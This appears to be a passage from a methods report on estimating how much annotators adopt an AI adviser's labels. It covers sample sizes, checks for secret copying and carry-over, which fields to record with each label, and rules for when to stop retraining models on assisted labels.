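Labels from one person resemble each other, so this estimate is less precise than one from 10,000 independent labels would be. If agreement with the adviser has a correlation of 0.02 between any two labels from the same person, that person's 100 labels carry about as much information as 34 labels from different people. The table shows the resulting precision for different sizes of the unassisted arm. It assumes that unassisted labels take 50 per cent longer, as in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, and leaves out the time spent asking for first answers.

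| Unassisted items | 95% interval around *w* = 0.4 | Extra annotator time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ± 0.15 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | ± 0.11 | 5% |
| 2,000 | ± 0.09 | 10% |
| 5,000 | ± 0.08 | 25% |

Beyond 2,000 items, a larger arm adds little precision. Using more annotators with fewer items each would help more.

The estimate depends on annotators in the unassisted arm working without assistance. If 30 per cent of them secretly copied the same adviser, *U* would rise to 79 per cent and *w* would appear to be only 0.14. Bans and copy-paste barriers reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. A second unassisted annotator should therefore label 500 of the 2,000 replies so that the project can calculate Zhang and colleagues' score. Each person would share only about 50 items with other annotators, so the score would be more informative about the arm as a whole than about individuals.

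Comparing the 1,000 first answers with the unassisted answers checks for carry-over. If the first answers match the adviser's labels more often, earlier advice has probably changed how people judge. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the check would detect a large change but could easily miss one of 3 points.

An average *w* also may not show how often people adopt the adviser's mistakes. Suppose experts check 300 replies from each arm without seeing any of the labels, and the adviser was wrong about 15 per cent of them. Each arm would then have only 45 mistakes from which to estimate *w*, with a margin of error of about 0.25. Project staff who suspect a particular kind of error should check more replies.

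These checks are possible only if the project stores more than the final label.

| What to record with each label | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Annotator, arm and date | Following changes in unaided judgement |
| Adviser's name, version and answer, even if hidden | Estimating *w* |
| What the annotator saw, and when | Separating assisted from unassisted labels |
| First answer, final answer and confidence | Measuring movement after advice |
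| "Don't know" answers | Finding items where advice replaces doubt |
| Time spent and any outside tools reported | Finding rushed or secretly assisted work |
| Version of the guidelines, and any model that helped write them | Tracing errors that people and models share |
| Reviewer's changes, and what the reviewer saw | Finding anchoring during review |

Both arms should offer "don't know" as an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult an AI about difficult film questions were much less likely to withhold an answer, even when all the AI's answers were wrong. Without a "don't know" option, an unaided guess and a confident judgement would be recorded as the same label.

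The project should decide in advance which results would make it stop retraining on assisted labels. One possible rule is to stop when the growth factor for bias under repeated retraining could reach 1, the threshold for runaway growth. Suppose training doubles any bias in the labels. Because a fifth of the labels are unassisted, the average adoption share across the dataset is 0.32, or 0.39 at the upper end of the interval. Doubling 0.39 gives a growth factor of 0.78, so retraining can continue. If *w* rose to 0.6 in a later round, the same calculation at the upper end would give about 1.06, and the project should stop.

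Advice may still do harm when *w* is low, so a second rule should compare models. The project trains one model on 1,500 unassisted labels and another on 1,500 assisted ones. It tests both on the 500 replies with two unassisted labels, after a third unassisted annotator has settled any disagreements. If exactly one of the models is right on a tenth of these replies, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 3 percentage points. The project should stop if the model trained on assisted labels is less accurate by more than this margin.

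If unaided annotators share a mistake, this test favours the unassisted labels, because the test labels will contain the same mistake. Where a task has confirmed answers, the project should test against those instead. For questions of taste, a loss of more than 3 points would show that advice had moved the model away from what people prefer on their own. The project could then retrain on the unassisted labels alone while it investigates the replies where the two models differ.
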